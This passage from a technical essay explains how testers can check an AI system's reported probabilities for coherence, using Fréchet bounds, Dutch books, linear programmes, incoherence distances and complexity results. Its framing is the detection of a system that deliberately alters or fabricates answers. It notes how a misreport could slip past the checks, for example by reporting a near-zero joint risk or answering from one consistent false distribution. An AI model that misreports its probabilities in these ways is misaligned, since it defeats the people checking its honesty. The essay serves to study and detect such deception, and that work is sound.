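A tester can use these bounds to choose questions whose answers are tightly constrained. If the system gives B a probability of 0.97, then "A and B" can be at most 3 percentage points less likely than A, so asking about it is almost a disguised way of asking about A again. If the system's processing supports 0.40 for A but it reports 0.20, an honest answer for "A and B" would fall between 0.37 and 0.40. That would expose the change, because "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

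Rare events need more care. If one event has a probability of 0.02, the interval for the conjunction is at most 2 percentage points wide, but it still includes zero. A system could therefore report a joint risk of zero when the true risk is 1.5% and still pass the check.

Further questions can narrow the interval. In the three-city example, if the system reports 0.10 for Paris with Madrid and 0.10 for Madrid with Rome, the first of the four extra conditions requires at least 0.30 for Paris with Rome. The Fréchet bounds alone allow anything from 0 to 0.5.

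Results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, show how much this leniency matters. Paleka and colleagues found that, on questions drawn from prediction markets, it failed 24% of checks of the Fréchet bounds on a conjunction, but 65% of checks of the exact equation linking "and" with "or". They counted a violation only if it was at least about as serious as giving two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total 110%.

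### Inconsistencies spread over many answers

Checking small groups of answers misses a contradiction that no small group contains. Suppose a system reports a 0.5 chance of rain for each of ten towns along a road. For each of the nine neighbouring pairs, it reports a 0.475 chance of rain in both towns, which means that neighbours have the same weather with probability 0.95. The weather in the first and last towns can differ only if it changes somewhere along the road, and the chance of that is at most 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The two end towns therefore have the same weather with probability at least 0.55, so the chance of rain in both must be at least 0.275. If the system reports 0.20, its answers are incoherent. Yet every pair of towns passes the check, and so does every group of nine, because leaving out any town breaks the loop of reported pairs. The tester would have to examine all 20 reports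 together to find the conflict.

Feng allows an error of 5 points in each comparison, and points out that errors within this tolerance can add up. If a system answers a separate yes/no question about each of four options, and each answer is 5 points above that option's share in a forced choice, all four comparisons pass, but the four answers add up to 120%.

The same problem arises when different components of a system answer different questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, describes an agent that asked four specialist components about the largest stock-market debut of a US AI startup in 2026. Each estimated the probability that the company would come from one of four sectors: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Each number was acceptable alone, but they added up to 2.50 instead of 1 because no component had the information that the four sectors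 covered every possibility. Kotawala proves that when each question goes to one component, coherent components guarantee a coherent whole only if no constraint between components rules out any combination of their answers.

Checking pairs of sectors would have exposed that agent, since four numbers averaging 0.625 must include two that add up to more than 1. But if each component had reported 0.4, checking pairs would have missed the problem, because every pair would have added up to 0.8 even though the total was 1.6.

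Writing out every condition is practical only for small sets of events. Two events and their conjunction have four conditions, and three events and their pairwise conjunctions have 16. Filipp and Svozil's software produces 684 for two groups of three events and the nine conjunctions that take one event from each group. A tester can avoid listing conditions by having a computer search for a distribution that fits all the reports at once.

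## Testing a whole set exactly with a linear programme

Searching for a distribution that fits all the reports is a *linear programme*, a problem of making a weighted sum of unknowns as large or as small as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard software solves such problems and provides a proof of the result that anyone can check by hand. The proof is a distribution that reproduces the reports if they are coherent, and a Dutch book if they are not.

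### The incidence matrix and the coherent polytope

The *incidence matrix*, *M*, has a row for each event and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the event is true in that atom and 0 if it is false. The table below shows *M* for rain in Paris, Madrid and Rome and in each pair of cities. The column headings show where it rains, and the last column gives the reports, *p*, for the incoherent set with q = 0.15.

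| Event | None | Paris | Madrid | Rome | Paris, Madrid | Paris, Rome | Madrid, Rome | All | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Paris and Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Paris and Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
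| Madrid and Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

Let $\pi_j$ be the unknown weight of atom *j*. The probability of an event is the total weight of the columns where its row has a 1, so the reports are coherent exactly when some $\pi$ satisfies

$$M\pi = p,\qquad \pi_j \ge 0,\qquad \sum_j \pi_j = 1.$$

Each column of *M* is one possible pattern of true and false, and its entries are the coordinates of a point. $M\pi$ is a weighted average of those points, so the coherent polytope, the set of all coherent report vectors, is the smallest solid without dents that contains them all. For two events and their conjunction, it had four corners in three dimensions. Here it has eight corners in six dimensions, and its 16 flat faces correspond to the 16 conditions for three events and their pairs.

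*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) shows that each face also corresponds to a package of tickets that never has negative value and is worth zero in as many atoms as possible. One such package contains a dollar in cash, a ticket on each pair of cities, and an obligation to pay a dollar for each city where it rains. It is worth a dollar if it rains in none or all of the cities, and nothing if it rains in one or two. A coherent system must therefore price it at zero or more. With the probabilities reported in the table, its price is 1 + 0.45 − 1.50 = −0.05, so the system would pay a bettor five cents to take it.

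If the tester has two answers about the same event, perhaps from different wordings of the question, each answer gets its own row in *M*. The two rows are identical, so the answers must be equal. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* calls this requirement the "law of one price". Andrews advises testing answers together only if the system gave them in the same assigned role, such as "you are a weather forecaster", because it is unclear whether a system should give the same probabilities in different roles.

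### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's theorem states that for any finite list of reports, there is either a distribution over the atoms that reproduces every report or a Dutch book, but not both.

A distribution $\pi$ that reproduces the reports and a set of bets that makes a profit in every atom cannot both exist. If $\pi$ reproduces the reports, a ticket on event *i* costs $p_i$ and pays $p_i$ on average over the atoms, weighted by $\pi$. The average profit on any set of bets is therefore zero, which is impossible if the profit is positive in every atom.

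To show that one of them must exist, consider two linear programmes. The first looks for the distribution that comes closest to the reports, where *d* is the largest gap between any report and the probability that the distribution gives:

$$\text{minimise } d \quad\text{subject to}\quad -d \le \sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j - p_i \le d \ \text{ for every event } i,\qquad \pi_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j\pi_j=1.$$

The second looks for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit, *g*, when the total number of one-dollar tickets bought and sold is at most 1 (fractions of a ticket are allowed):

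$$\text{maximise } g \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i) \ge g \ \text{ for every atom } j,\qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

No choice of bets can make *g* larger than *d*. Under any distribution $\pi$, the average profit is the sum of each stake $b_i$ times the gap between $\pi$'s probability for event *i* and its reported probability. No gap is larger than *d*, and the stakes total at most 1, so the average is at most *d*. The profit in the worst atom cannot exceed the average.

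These programmes are *duals* of each other, so the smallest *d* equals the largest *g* by the duality theorem of linear programming. If no distribution reproduces the reports, the smallest *d* is above zero, and so is the largest *g*. A Dutch book therefore exists, which completes the proof.

Geometrically, if the reports lie outside the coherent polytope, a flat surface can separate them from it, and the bettor's stakes give the direction in which to cross that surface. Hess and Levine prove the theorem this way using Farkas' lemma, a result about when a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

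The duality argument also shows how incoherent a set of reports is. The most a bettor can be sure of winning per dollar of total stake equals the smallest *d* for which changing every report by at most *d* restores coherence. This *d* is the incoherence distance in the *maximum norm*, which measures a set of changes by the largest one. In Andrews and Sarkar's baseline, for example, the guaranteed profit averaged about a fifth of a cent, so changes of about a fifth of a percentage point per report would have been enough on average.

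The result also explains why rounding a coherent system's probabilities can create only a small sure profit. The unrounded probabilities are coherent, and they differ from the reported ones only by the rounding.

Computing *d* is better than testing whether $M\pi = p$ has an exact solution. In *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig point out that coherent reports can become incoherent after an arbitrarily small change, including the computer's rounding error. They recommend a tolerance larger than that error but much smaller than the rounding in the reports.

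### The three cities worked through

For the reports in the table, the bettor's best strategy is to sell a ticket on each city and buy one on each pair. The bettor collects $1.50 and spends $0.45, which leaves $1.05 before the weather is known. At q = 0.10, the pairs cost $0.30, which leaves $1.20.

| Number of cities with rain | Paid out on single cities | Received on pairs | Profit at q = 0.15 | Profit at q = 0.10 |
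|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

The table covers all eight atoms, because the profit depends only on how many cities have rain. At q = 0.15 the bettor gains at least $0.05 on six tickets, or about 0.0083 per dollar of stake. The incoherence distance is therefore at least 0.0083.

To show that the distance is at most 0.05/6, we need a coherent set in which no report has changed by more than that. Lowering each single-city report to 0.4917 and raising each pair to 0.1583 gives such a set. It is coherent because its numbers come from the distribution that puts 0.1583 on each atom with rain in exactly two cities, 0.175 on each atom with rain in exactly one, and zero on the other two atoms. The Dutch book shows that the distance is at least 0.05/6, so it is exactly 0.05/6.

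At q = 0.10, the same bets guarantee a profit of $0.20 on six tickets, and the distance is about 0.033. At q = 0.20, they would lose $0.10 if it rained in one or two cities, and no other bets would guarantee a profit, because that set is coherent.

The distance can be much smaller than the visible gap between reports. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return example, the reports for the two narrow ranges added up to 3.34 points less than the report for the wide one, but the distance is only 1.11 points because adjusting each of the three reports by a third of the gap closes it.

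Adding questions can never reduce the distance, since a bettor can ignore the new tickets, but it need not increase it. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe how someone with incoherent probabilities can always answer a new question without becoming more incoherent, by using the probability from one of the nearest coherent sets. A system that could see its earlier answers and do this calculation would never have to increase its distance.

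### Other ways to measure the distance

The maximum norm comes from capping the total stake. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) instead divides the sure loss by the amount that one side puts at risk. De Bona and Staffel cap each bet separately at one dollar. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) showed that the largest sure profit under that cap equals the *Manhattan distance*, the smallest possible total of all the changes. Capping the sum of the squared stakes gives the *Euclidean distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

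The choice affects both the distance and which coherent set is nearest. For example, a system answering the 14 questions about four bins might base its honest answers on probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, then change only its report for the lowest bin, B0, from 0.15 to 0.05.

| Distance | Three cities, q = 0.15 | One altered report out of 14 | Value for B0 in the nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|
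| Maximum change | 0.0083 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Euclidean | 0.0204 | 0.090 | 0.13 |
| Manhattan | 0.0500 | 0.100 | 0.15 |

Minimising the largest change spreads the correction over many reports, so it moves B0 only halfway back and changes honest answers to make up the difference. Minimising the Manhattan distance tends to make a few large corrections and recovers the original 0.15, so it is more useful for locating a single altered answer among many honest ones. This minimisation is also a linear programme, which *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) sets up with two variables for each report, one for how far it moves up and one for how far it moves down.

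The maximum norm also differs from the Manhattan distance in reflecting only the worst conflict. Suppose a system reports 60% for rain and 60% for no rain in one city. The maximum-norm distance is 0.1 and the Manhattan distance is 0.2. If the system does the same for ten more cities, with no logical connections between the cities' weather, the maximum-norm distance stays at 0.1 while the Manhattan distance rises to 2.2. De Bona and Staffel prefer the cap on each bet for this reason. Andrews and Sarkar's measure has the same limitation as the maximum norm. When they combined the questions about two stocks, without any that linked the stocks, the result for each pair was the larger of the two separate distances.

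Euclidean distance needs a quadratic programme, which is slightly harder to solve. But replacing the reports with the nearest coherent set by this measure reduces the total squared error by at least the square of the distance, however the events turn out. Kotawala proves this from the geometry of the polytope. For the two 60% reports, the nearest coherent set is 50% and 50%. Whether or not it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50, a drop equal to the squared distance of 0.02.

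Hess and Levine describe a more general theorem by Predd and colleagues, which covers any scoring rule that gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting their true probabilities. Each such rule has its own measure of distance. The logarithmic score's measure is far more sensitive near zero. Under it, a change from 0.001 to 0.101 is about 18 times as large as a change from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas the three distances in the table give both changes the same size. This sensitivity is useful when the tester is worried about understated small risks.

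None of these distances measures how harmful or dishonest a system is. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the size of a sure loss is a poor measure of how well a set of probabilities guides practical decisions. The nearest coherent set is also not necessarily what the system should have reported. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a forecaster gives one election event a probability of 0.40 and gives 0.50 to another that cannot be more likely than the first. The Euclidean correction moves both to 0.45, regardless of which forecast had better evidence.

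### Conditional reports

A conditional report also fits into the programme. If the system says that A has probability *c* given B, coherence requires

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = c\,P(B).$$

This is a linear constraint on the atom weights because *c* is a known number. The matching bet is a ticket on A that is called off and refunded if B is false.

An example from De Bona and Staffel can be restated with weather. A system reports probabilities of 0.40 for rain in both Paris and Madrid, 0.40 for rain in Paris only, 0.80 for rain in Paris and 0.20 for no rain there. Its probability for rain in Madrid given rain in Paris should therefore be 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, but it reports 0.40. A bettor can exploit this with tickets that pay $1 if they win. The bettor sells the system a ticket on rain in both cities for 40 cents and two-fifths of a ticket on no rain in Paris for 8 cents, then buys from it a ticket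 on rain in Madrid for 40 cents, refundable if Paris is dry. This leaves the bettor with 8 cents, which is kept whatever the weather. If Paris is dry, the 40-cent refund covers the 40 cents owed on the two-fifths ticket. If it rains in both cities, the bettor collects $1 on the Madrid ticket and pays $1 on the ticket for both cities. If it rains only in Paris, no ticket pays out.

The constraint stops working when P(B) can be zero, because any *c* then satisfies it. Walley and colleagues give the example of a system that reports 0.6 for A given B and 0.5 for "not A" given B. These conflict, since they should add up to 1. Yet if the tester has no other information about B, the programme finds a solution by giving B a probability of zero. No bettor can be sure of a profit either, because every bet is called off if B is false. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018)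 states that a solution is then necessary for coherence but not sufficient.

A stricter test fixes the problem by checking whether any set of conditional bets makes a profit in every atom where at least one of them goes ahead. The tester finds the conditions that have probability zero in every solution, keeps only the atoms in which at least one of those conditions is true, and retests the reports that depend on those conditions. In the example, this leaves only the atoms in which B is true. The two reports must then add up to 1, but they total 1.1, so the set fails. Walley and colleagues give an algorithm that always determines whether a set passes after a limited number of linear programmes.

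A simpler precaution is to ask for the probability of B as well. Any positive answer turns the conflict into an ordinary Dutch book, but a small answer can make the conflict look trivial. If the system reports 0.02 for B, the two conditional reports above guarantee a profit of only about 0.001 per dollar, even though they are inconsistent by 10 percentage points. The programme measures the gap between P(A and B) and *c* × P(B), and both are tiny when B is rare. A tester checking whether a system is consistent about what would follow from an unlikely event should therefore test the conditional answers separately, within the atoms where that event happens.

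### The range left for one answer

The same constraints can show what a set of reports implies about the probability of another event. The tester keeps $M\pi = p$ and finds the smallest and largest total weight on the atoms in which the new event is true. Every value between these limits is possible, because a mixture of two distributions that fit the reports fits them too. Boole posed this problem in 1854. De Finetti solved it for unconditional probabilities and later called the result "the fundamental theorem of probability".

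For the coherent three-city set, with q = 0.20, the probability of rain in all three cities must lie between 0 and 0.10, and the probability of rain in at least one must lie between 0.90 and 1. The Fréchet bounds, which use only the single-city reports, allow 0 to 0.50 and 0.50 to 1, respectively.

Even a large set of reported probabilities may leave a wide range for another probability. Walley and colleagues consider a tournament of three football matches, with a probability for each of the 27 combinations of results. These probabilities are coherent, but they only narrow one team's chance of winning the tournament to between 0.325 and 0.53, because some combinations leave teams level on points, and goals or a random draw then decide the winner.

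The range shows which answers could fit with the other reports. If those reports are honest and the system's information supports a coherent set of probabilities, an honest answer must fall within the range. An answer outside it is therefore fabricated, though one inside could still be false. In the q = 0.20 set, if the tester leaves out the report for Madrid and Rome, the other five reports allow any value from 0.10 to 0.50 for it. A question about rain in all three cities is a stricter check, because its range is only 10 percentage points wide.

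Entering rounded reports as intervals, such as 32.5% to 33.5% for 33%, prevents failures caused by rounding alone. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also uses intervals for a system that declines to give a precise number. A wide interval can express honest ignorance, but if no distribution fits all the intervals, the reports are incoherent, however wide the intervals are.

### Reading the certificate

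The winning set of bets is a *certificate* of incoherence. Anyone can check it by adding up the profit in each atom, without trusting the software that found it. The reports with non-zero stakes form a conflicting group, and at least one of them must change to restore coherence. The bettor buys tickets that are too cheap compared with the rest of the group and sells those that are too expensive, so the direction of each bet shows whether the reported probability is too low or too high relative to the others.

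In the three-city case, the certificate shows that the single-city probabilities are too high relative to the pair probabilities. A system could produce this pattern by understating the risk of rain in two cities at once or by exaggerating the risk in each city.

The bounding programme shows that the test cannot identify which report is false. At q = 0.15, if the tester leaves out the report for Paris, the other five require a value between 0.15 and 0.45, but the system reported 0.50. If the tester instead leaves out the joint report for Paris and Madrid, the others require a value between 0.20 and 0.50, but the system reported 0.15. By symmetry, each of the six reports looks false if the tester assumes the other five are honest. Changing any one of them by 0.05 would restore coherence.

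With more overlapping questions, the test can sometimes identify a single report that conflicts with the rest. When the system altered only its report for B0, the other 13 answers still fitted together, and leaving out any other single report would not have resolved the conflict. This doesn't prove that the B0 report is the false one, because the same numbers could come from a system that drew 13 answers from a false distribution and gave its honest probability of 0.05 for B0 by mistake. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs information from outside the reports.

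The cap can also affect which group the certificate identifies. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If the cap is on the total stake, the best strategy is to sell a ticket that pays $1 on each outcome, for a sure profit of $0.50. If the cap is on the money the bettor risks, it is better to sell tickets on only the first two outcomes. These bring in $1.30, and at most one pays out, so the sure profit is $0.30. The bettor risks $0.40 on one ticket and $0.30 on the other, so the return is 3/7, compared with 1/3 for selling all three.

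The smaller group is more informative because it shows that at least one of the first two reports must change, whatever happens to the third. The larger group leaves open that only the third is wrong. To find a smaller group, the tester can remove reports one at a time, putting a report back only if the rest are coherent without it.

However, correcting a small group may not be enough. If the system lowers the first two reports to 0.5 each, they no longer conflict, but the three reports still add up to 1.2. De Bona and Finger conclude that minimal conflicting groups are not suitable for analysing probabilistic inconsistency. These groups are still useful for deciding which answers to recheck first, provided the tester reruns the full programme after each correction.

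## Testing large sets: hardness, local checks and semidefinite relaxation

The exact test needs an unknown weight for every atom, and each unrestricted event that the tester adds doubles the number of atoms. Twenty events have 1,048,576 atoms. Fifty have about $10^{15}$, which a computer would need 13 days to list at a billion per second. Andrews notes that the linear programme takes polynomial time in the number of atoms and events, meaning that the time is at most some fixed power of those numbers. But the number of atoms grows exponentially with the number of events, so this limit on the time does too.

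The number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of atoms. Asking about 20 events and all their pairs takes 210 questions, and 50 events take 1,275. Bins also help, since the 14 questions about one stock involve only four atoms. But linking ten stocks with four bins each gives $4^{10}$ atoms, or 1,048,576 again. The number grows even faster when statements can be true, false or neither, as in the study by Dies and colleagues. There, 20 statements would have about 3.5 billion combinations, although four conditions are enough to settle any one pair.

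For a large set, the tester can look for an exact method that avoids listing the atoms, or choose questions whose links keep the problem small. Otherwise the tester must use a *relaxation*, an easier test that every coherent set passes. A set that fails a relaxation is therefore incoherent, but some incoherent sets may also pass.

### Why the exact test is hard

Computer scientists call the exact test *probabilistic satisfiability*. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that it is NP-complete.

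Coherence always has a short proof. If *k* reports are coherent, some distribution with at most *k* + 1 non-zero weights reproduces them. For 210 reports on 20 events, such a distribution needs at most 211 of the roughly one million atoms. Anyone who has those atoms and their weights can check the proof by addition.

Second, finding such a list is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves all such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

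Checking coherence is hard even when every question concerns a single event or a pair of events. Georgakopoulos and colleagues' proof starts from a colouring puzzle, which is equivalent to seating guests at three tables so that no two enemies sit together. Each guest has three possible events, one for sitting at each table. A system reports 1/3 for each of these events, 0 for any guest being at two tables at once, and 0 for any two enemies sharing a table. If the reports are coherent, every atom with positive weight places each guest at exactly one table and no enemies together, so it is a valid seating plan. Conversely, any valid plan gives two more by moving everyone round by one or two tables, and giving each of the three plans a weight of 1/3 reproduces the reports. The reports are therefore coherent exactly when a valid seating plan exists.

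Pitowsky (*Correlation polytopes*, 1991) studied the geometry of solids of this kind, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* credits both works with the result that checking full coherence is NP-complete. Three events and their pairs need only 16 conditions. But *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that once questions combine two events, no list of linear conditions of polynomial length can guarantee coherence, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

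Incoherence is harder to prove than coherence. A Dutch book against 1,275 reports has only 1,275 stakes, but verifying it requires showing that it makes a profit in all $10^{15}$ atoms. This is easy if the bets involve only a few events, or if a general argument covers every atom. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives an example in which a doctor believes that every patient with a disease has at least two of three genes, but each gene occurs in 60% of patients. The average number of genes per patient is then 1.8, which is impossible if everyone has at least two, so there is no need to check the eight atoms individually.

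NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many large sets are easier to test. Finger describes a practical exact method called *column generation*, outlined below.

1. Solve the linear programme with a small selection of atoms. If those atoms can reproduce the reports, the set is coherent.
2. If not, the solution supplies a set of bets that would be a Dutch book if no other atoms existed.
3. Search for an atom in which those bets fail to make a profit. If there is one, add it to the selection and start again.
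4. If there is none, the bets are a genuine Dutch book.

The third step is the difficult one. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that it amounts to finding the true/false pattern that satisfies statements with the greatest total weight, a problem known to be hard. Modern logic solvers often handle such searches well, but they are not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

### Conditional answers

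A system may also answer conditional questions about so many possibilities that nobody could write all the answers down. Suppose it gives the probability of any pattern of wet and dry towns in France given any pattern in Spain, and the reverse. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studied whether a single joint distribution could produce both sets of answers when two arithmetic circuits compute them on request. These circuits are fixed arrangements of additions and multiplications, and with one extra operation they can simulate common kinds of neural network.

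Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two patterns for France, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ two patterns for Spain. Write *f* for the system's answers about France given Spain, and *s* for its answers about Spain given France. If all the probabilities are positive, the answers are compatible exactly when every choice of four patterns satisfies

$$\frac{f(x_1|y_1)\,f(x_2|y_2)}{f(x_1|y_2)\,f(x_2|y_1)}=\frac{s(y_1|x_1)\,s(y_2|x_2)}{s(y_2|x_1)\,s(y_1|x_2)}.$$

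Compatible answers satisfy this because each of their conditional probabilities is a joint probability divided by the probability of its condition. Those divisors cancel, leaving the same ratio of joint probabilities on each side.

The smallest case has one town in each country. Suppose a system gives rain in Paris a probability of 0.8 if it rains in Madrid and 0.4 if it does not. It gives rain in Madrid a probability of 0.6 if it rains in Paris and 0.5 if it does not. With rain as the first pattern and no rain as the second, the left side is (0.8 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.2) = 6 and the right side is (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.4 × 0.5) = 1.5. The two sides differ, so no joint distribution fits these answers. If the system changed the 0.5 to 0.2, both sides would be 6 and a joint distribution would exist.

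A violation is quick to verify, because the check uses only eight conditional probabilities and a few multiplications and divisions. Finding one may take far longer. With 20 towns in each country, each country has about a million patterns. Comparing one fixed reference pattern per country with all the others is enough, but that still leaves about $10^{12}$ identities to check.

Emerson's proof of hardness shows how difficult a violation can be to find. The proof works for any logical formula; with 20 true/false variables, each French pattern stands for one way of setting them. The system answers every question with equal probabilities, except when the condition is a French pattern that makes the formula false. It then gives the matching Spanish pattern twice the weight of the others. Finding a violation therefore requires finding a setting that makes the formula false, and there may be only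 one among about a million, or none. Emerson concludes that the problem is co-NP-complete, the mirror image of NP-complete, because the short proof is of incompatibility rather than compatibility.

The two results differ because the tester starts with a list of reports in one case and with circuits in the other. A conflict in a list of 210 reports may involve all of them, even though the list is short. Emerson's circuits contain an astronomical number of answers, but if those answers conflict, there is a set of eight among them that conflicts.

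That guarantee fails when some probabilities are zero. The tester must multiply out the fractions to avoid dividing by zero. If both products are then zero, the identity holds trivially, and a conflict may appear only along a longer loop. In an example Emerson takes from earlier work, each side has three possible values and every four-pattern identity holds. But following the conditional probabilities around a loop of six combinations shows that one combination would have to be eight times as probable as itself. With large circuits, such loops can be exponentially long. Emerson proves that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly only over an enormous time. Researchers generally believe that these are harder than NP-complete problems.

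Emerson infers that models that are both flexible and fast must sometimes give incompatible conditional answers. This is a reason to expect some failures from honest systems, although a worst-case theorem does not establish how many. A liar can answer every question from one simple false distribution, so the difficulty of checking does not automatically make lying harder.

### Questions that keep the exact test small

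The hard cases have tangled links. If the linked pairs form no closed loop, pairwise checks are enough, and the tester can also calculate exact limits for new questions. Wald and Globerson (2017), in *Robust Conditional Probabilities*, show that the exponentially large linear programme then shrinks to polynomial size. For some questions a formula replaces the programme entirely. To get the lowest possible probability that all the events happen, add up the pair reports, then subtract each single report once for every pair it belongs to beyond the first. (If the result is negative, the limit is zero.)

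In the example of ten towns along a road, the probabilities for the nine neighbouring pairs are 0.475 each and add up to 4.275. Each of the eight middle towns belongs to two pairs, so we subtract its 0.5 probability of rain once, for a total of 8 × 0.5 = 4. This leaves 0.275 as a lower limit on the probability of rain in all ten towns, and therefore also on the probability of rain in both the first and last towns. The tester gets this limit without considering any of the 1,024 atoms.

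Pairwise checks can miss inconsistencies when there is a loop, but the exact test is not necessarily slow in that case. *Consistency Checking and Querying in Probabilistic Databases under Integrity Constraints* (Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi, 2013) studies databases in which each record has a probability and certain records cannot be true together. Checking consistency is NP-complete in general, but the paper gives polynomial-time methods for cases where the groups of conflicting records form a tree-like structure or a single ring.

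The difficulty of the test depends more on the overlap between groups of linked events than on the number of events. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) uses a *tree decomposition*, which covers the events with overlapping groups arranged as a tree. A linear programme finds a distribution for each group, requiring the distributions of neighbouring groups to agree on the events they share. Joining these distributions one at a time then produces a distribution over all the events.

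Suppose a tester arranges 50 events in 16 groups of five, with each group sharing two events with the next, and asks only about events within the same group. Each group has 32 atoms, so the whole programme has 512 unknown weights, and its result is exact. However, the tester cannot ask how events that are not in the same group are related. Limiting only the number of links per event does not make the problem tractable, because according to *Gateways to Tractability* it remains NP-complete for true/false variables even if none is linked to more than eight others.

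### Checking every small group

When the questions don't have such a convenient structure, the tester can relax the test and check only whether every small group of answers is coherent. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy connects this relaxation to a bettor who can bet on at most *k* reports at a time. The largest profit this bettor can guarantee per dollar staked equals the largest incoherence distance, in the maximum norm, of any group of up to *k* reports.

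The proof applies the duality between profit and distance to one group at a time. A bettor who stays within a group needs to know only the possible outcomes of that group's events. Allowing more bets can only increase the guaranteed profit, and when *k* reaches the total number of reports, the bettor is as unrestricted as de Finetti's. For a fixed *k*, the number of groups grows polynomially with the number of reports and each group needs a small linear programme, so the check takes polynomial time.

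Here *k* counts reports, not events. With three cities at 0.5 and all pairs at q = 0.15, any five of the six reports are coherent, so a bettor needs all six to guarantee a profit, which is 5 cents on six tickets. Checking every group of six among 210 reports would take about $10^{11}$ checks. Checking the six reports for each set of three events takes far fewer, with 1,140 checks for 20 events and 19,600 for 50.

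A reasoner with limited computing power can be fully coherent, even though full coherence is NP-hard to check. For example, one that treats all events as independent can calculate any pair's probability with a single multiplication. Dragonevskiy therefore goes too far in arguing from this hardness that any such reasoner can be coherent only up to some level *k*. It is hard to check arbitrary reports and to keep a flexible model coherent. Dragonevskiy also predicts that training a model against bettors at one level should not make it more coherent at the next. The paper's own experiment counts against a sharp boundary. Training cut the losses from negation bets about a hundredfold, and in every run the improvement carried over to an untrained, higher-level pattern.

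No fixed group size is enough to test every set. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with plain claims instead of probabilities. Each claim states that two neighbouring true/false quantities in a chain are equal or that they are opposite, and a last claim states that the two ends are equal. The claims are consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even. Switching any one claim between "equal" and "opposite" therefore changes whether the set is consistent, so a tester who has seen all but one claim cannot tell whether the whole set is consistent.

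The tester can strengthen checks on small groups of events by letting the groups share unknown probabilities. Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams introduced a relaxation of this kind in 1990. Every group of *k* events gets its own distribution, and any two groups must agree on the joint probabilities of the events they share, even if the tester never asked about those events together. With 50 events and groups of three, this takes 156,800 unknown weights instead of about $10^{15}$.

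This version catches the conflict among the ten towns, where the system reported only 0.20 for rain in both the first and the last. No group contains more than three towns, but groups share unknowns, so a limit found in one group also applies in others. If the first two towns are both wet with probability 0.475, and so are the second and third, then the first and third must both be wet with probability at least 0.475 + 0.475 − 0.5 = 0.45. In the group containing towns 1, 3 and 4, that limit implies a probability of at least 0.425 for towns 1 and 4. Each further town lowers the limit by 0.025, until it reaches 0.275 for towns 1 and 10, which is above the reported 0.20.

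### The moment matrix

A different relaxation looks at all the events at once, but uses only their single and pairwise probabilities. The *moment matrix* has a row and a column for a certain event, followed by a row and a column for each event in the questions. Each entry is the probability that the row's event and the column's event both happen. For the three cities with q = 0.10, it is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.1&0.1\\0.5&0.1&0.5&0.1\\0.5&0.1&0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

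Let $X_i$ be 1 if event *i* happens and 0 if it does not, with $X_0$ always 1. For any numbers $c_0,\dots,c_n$, a distribution behind the reports would give

$$\text{average of }\Bigl(\sum_i c_iX_i\Bigr)^2=\sum_{i,j}c_i\,c_j\,M_{ij}.$$

The left side is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. But if *M* has a negative eigenvalue, some choice of the $c_i$ makes the right side negative, so no distribution can exist. Choosing $c_0$ so that the sum averages zero minimizes the expression, which then equals the variance of the weighted sum of the other $X_i$. A negative eigenvalue therefore means that some weighted count of the events would have a negative variance.

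For the three cities, the useful count is simply the number of cities with rain. Its variance is 0.25 for each city plus 2(q − 0.25) for each pair:

$$3(0.25)+6(q-0.25).$$

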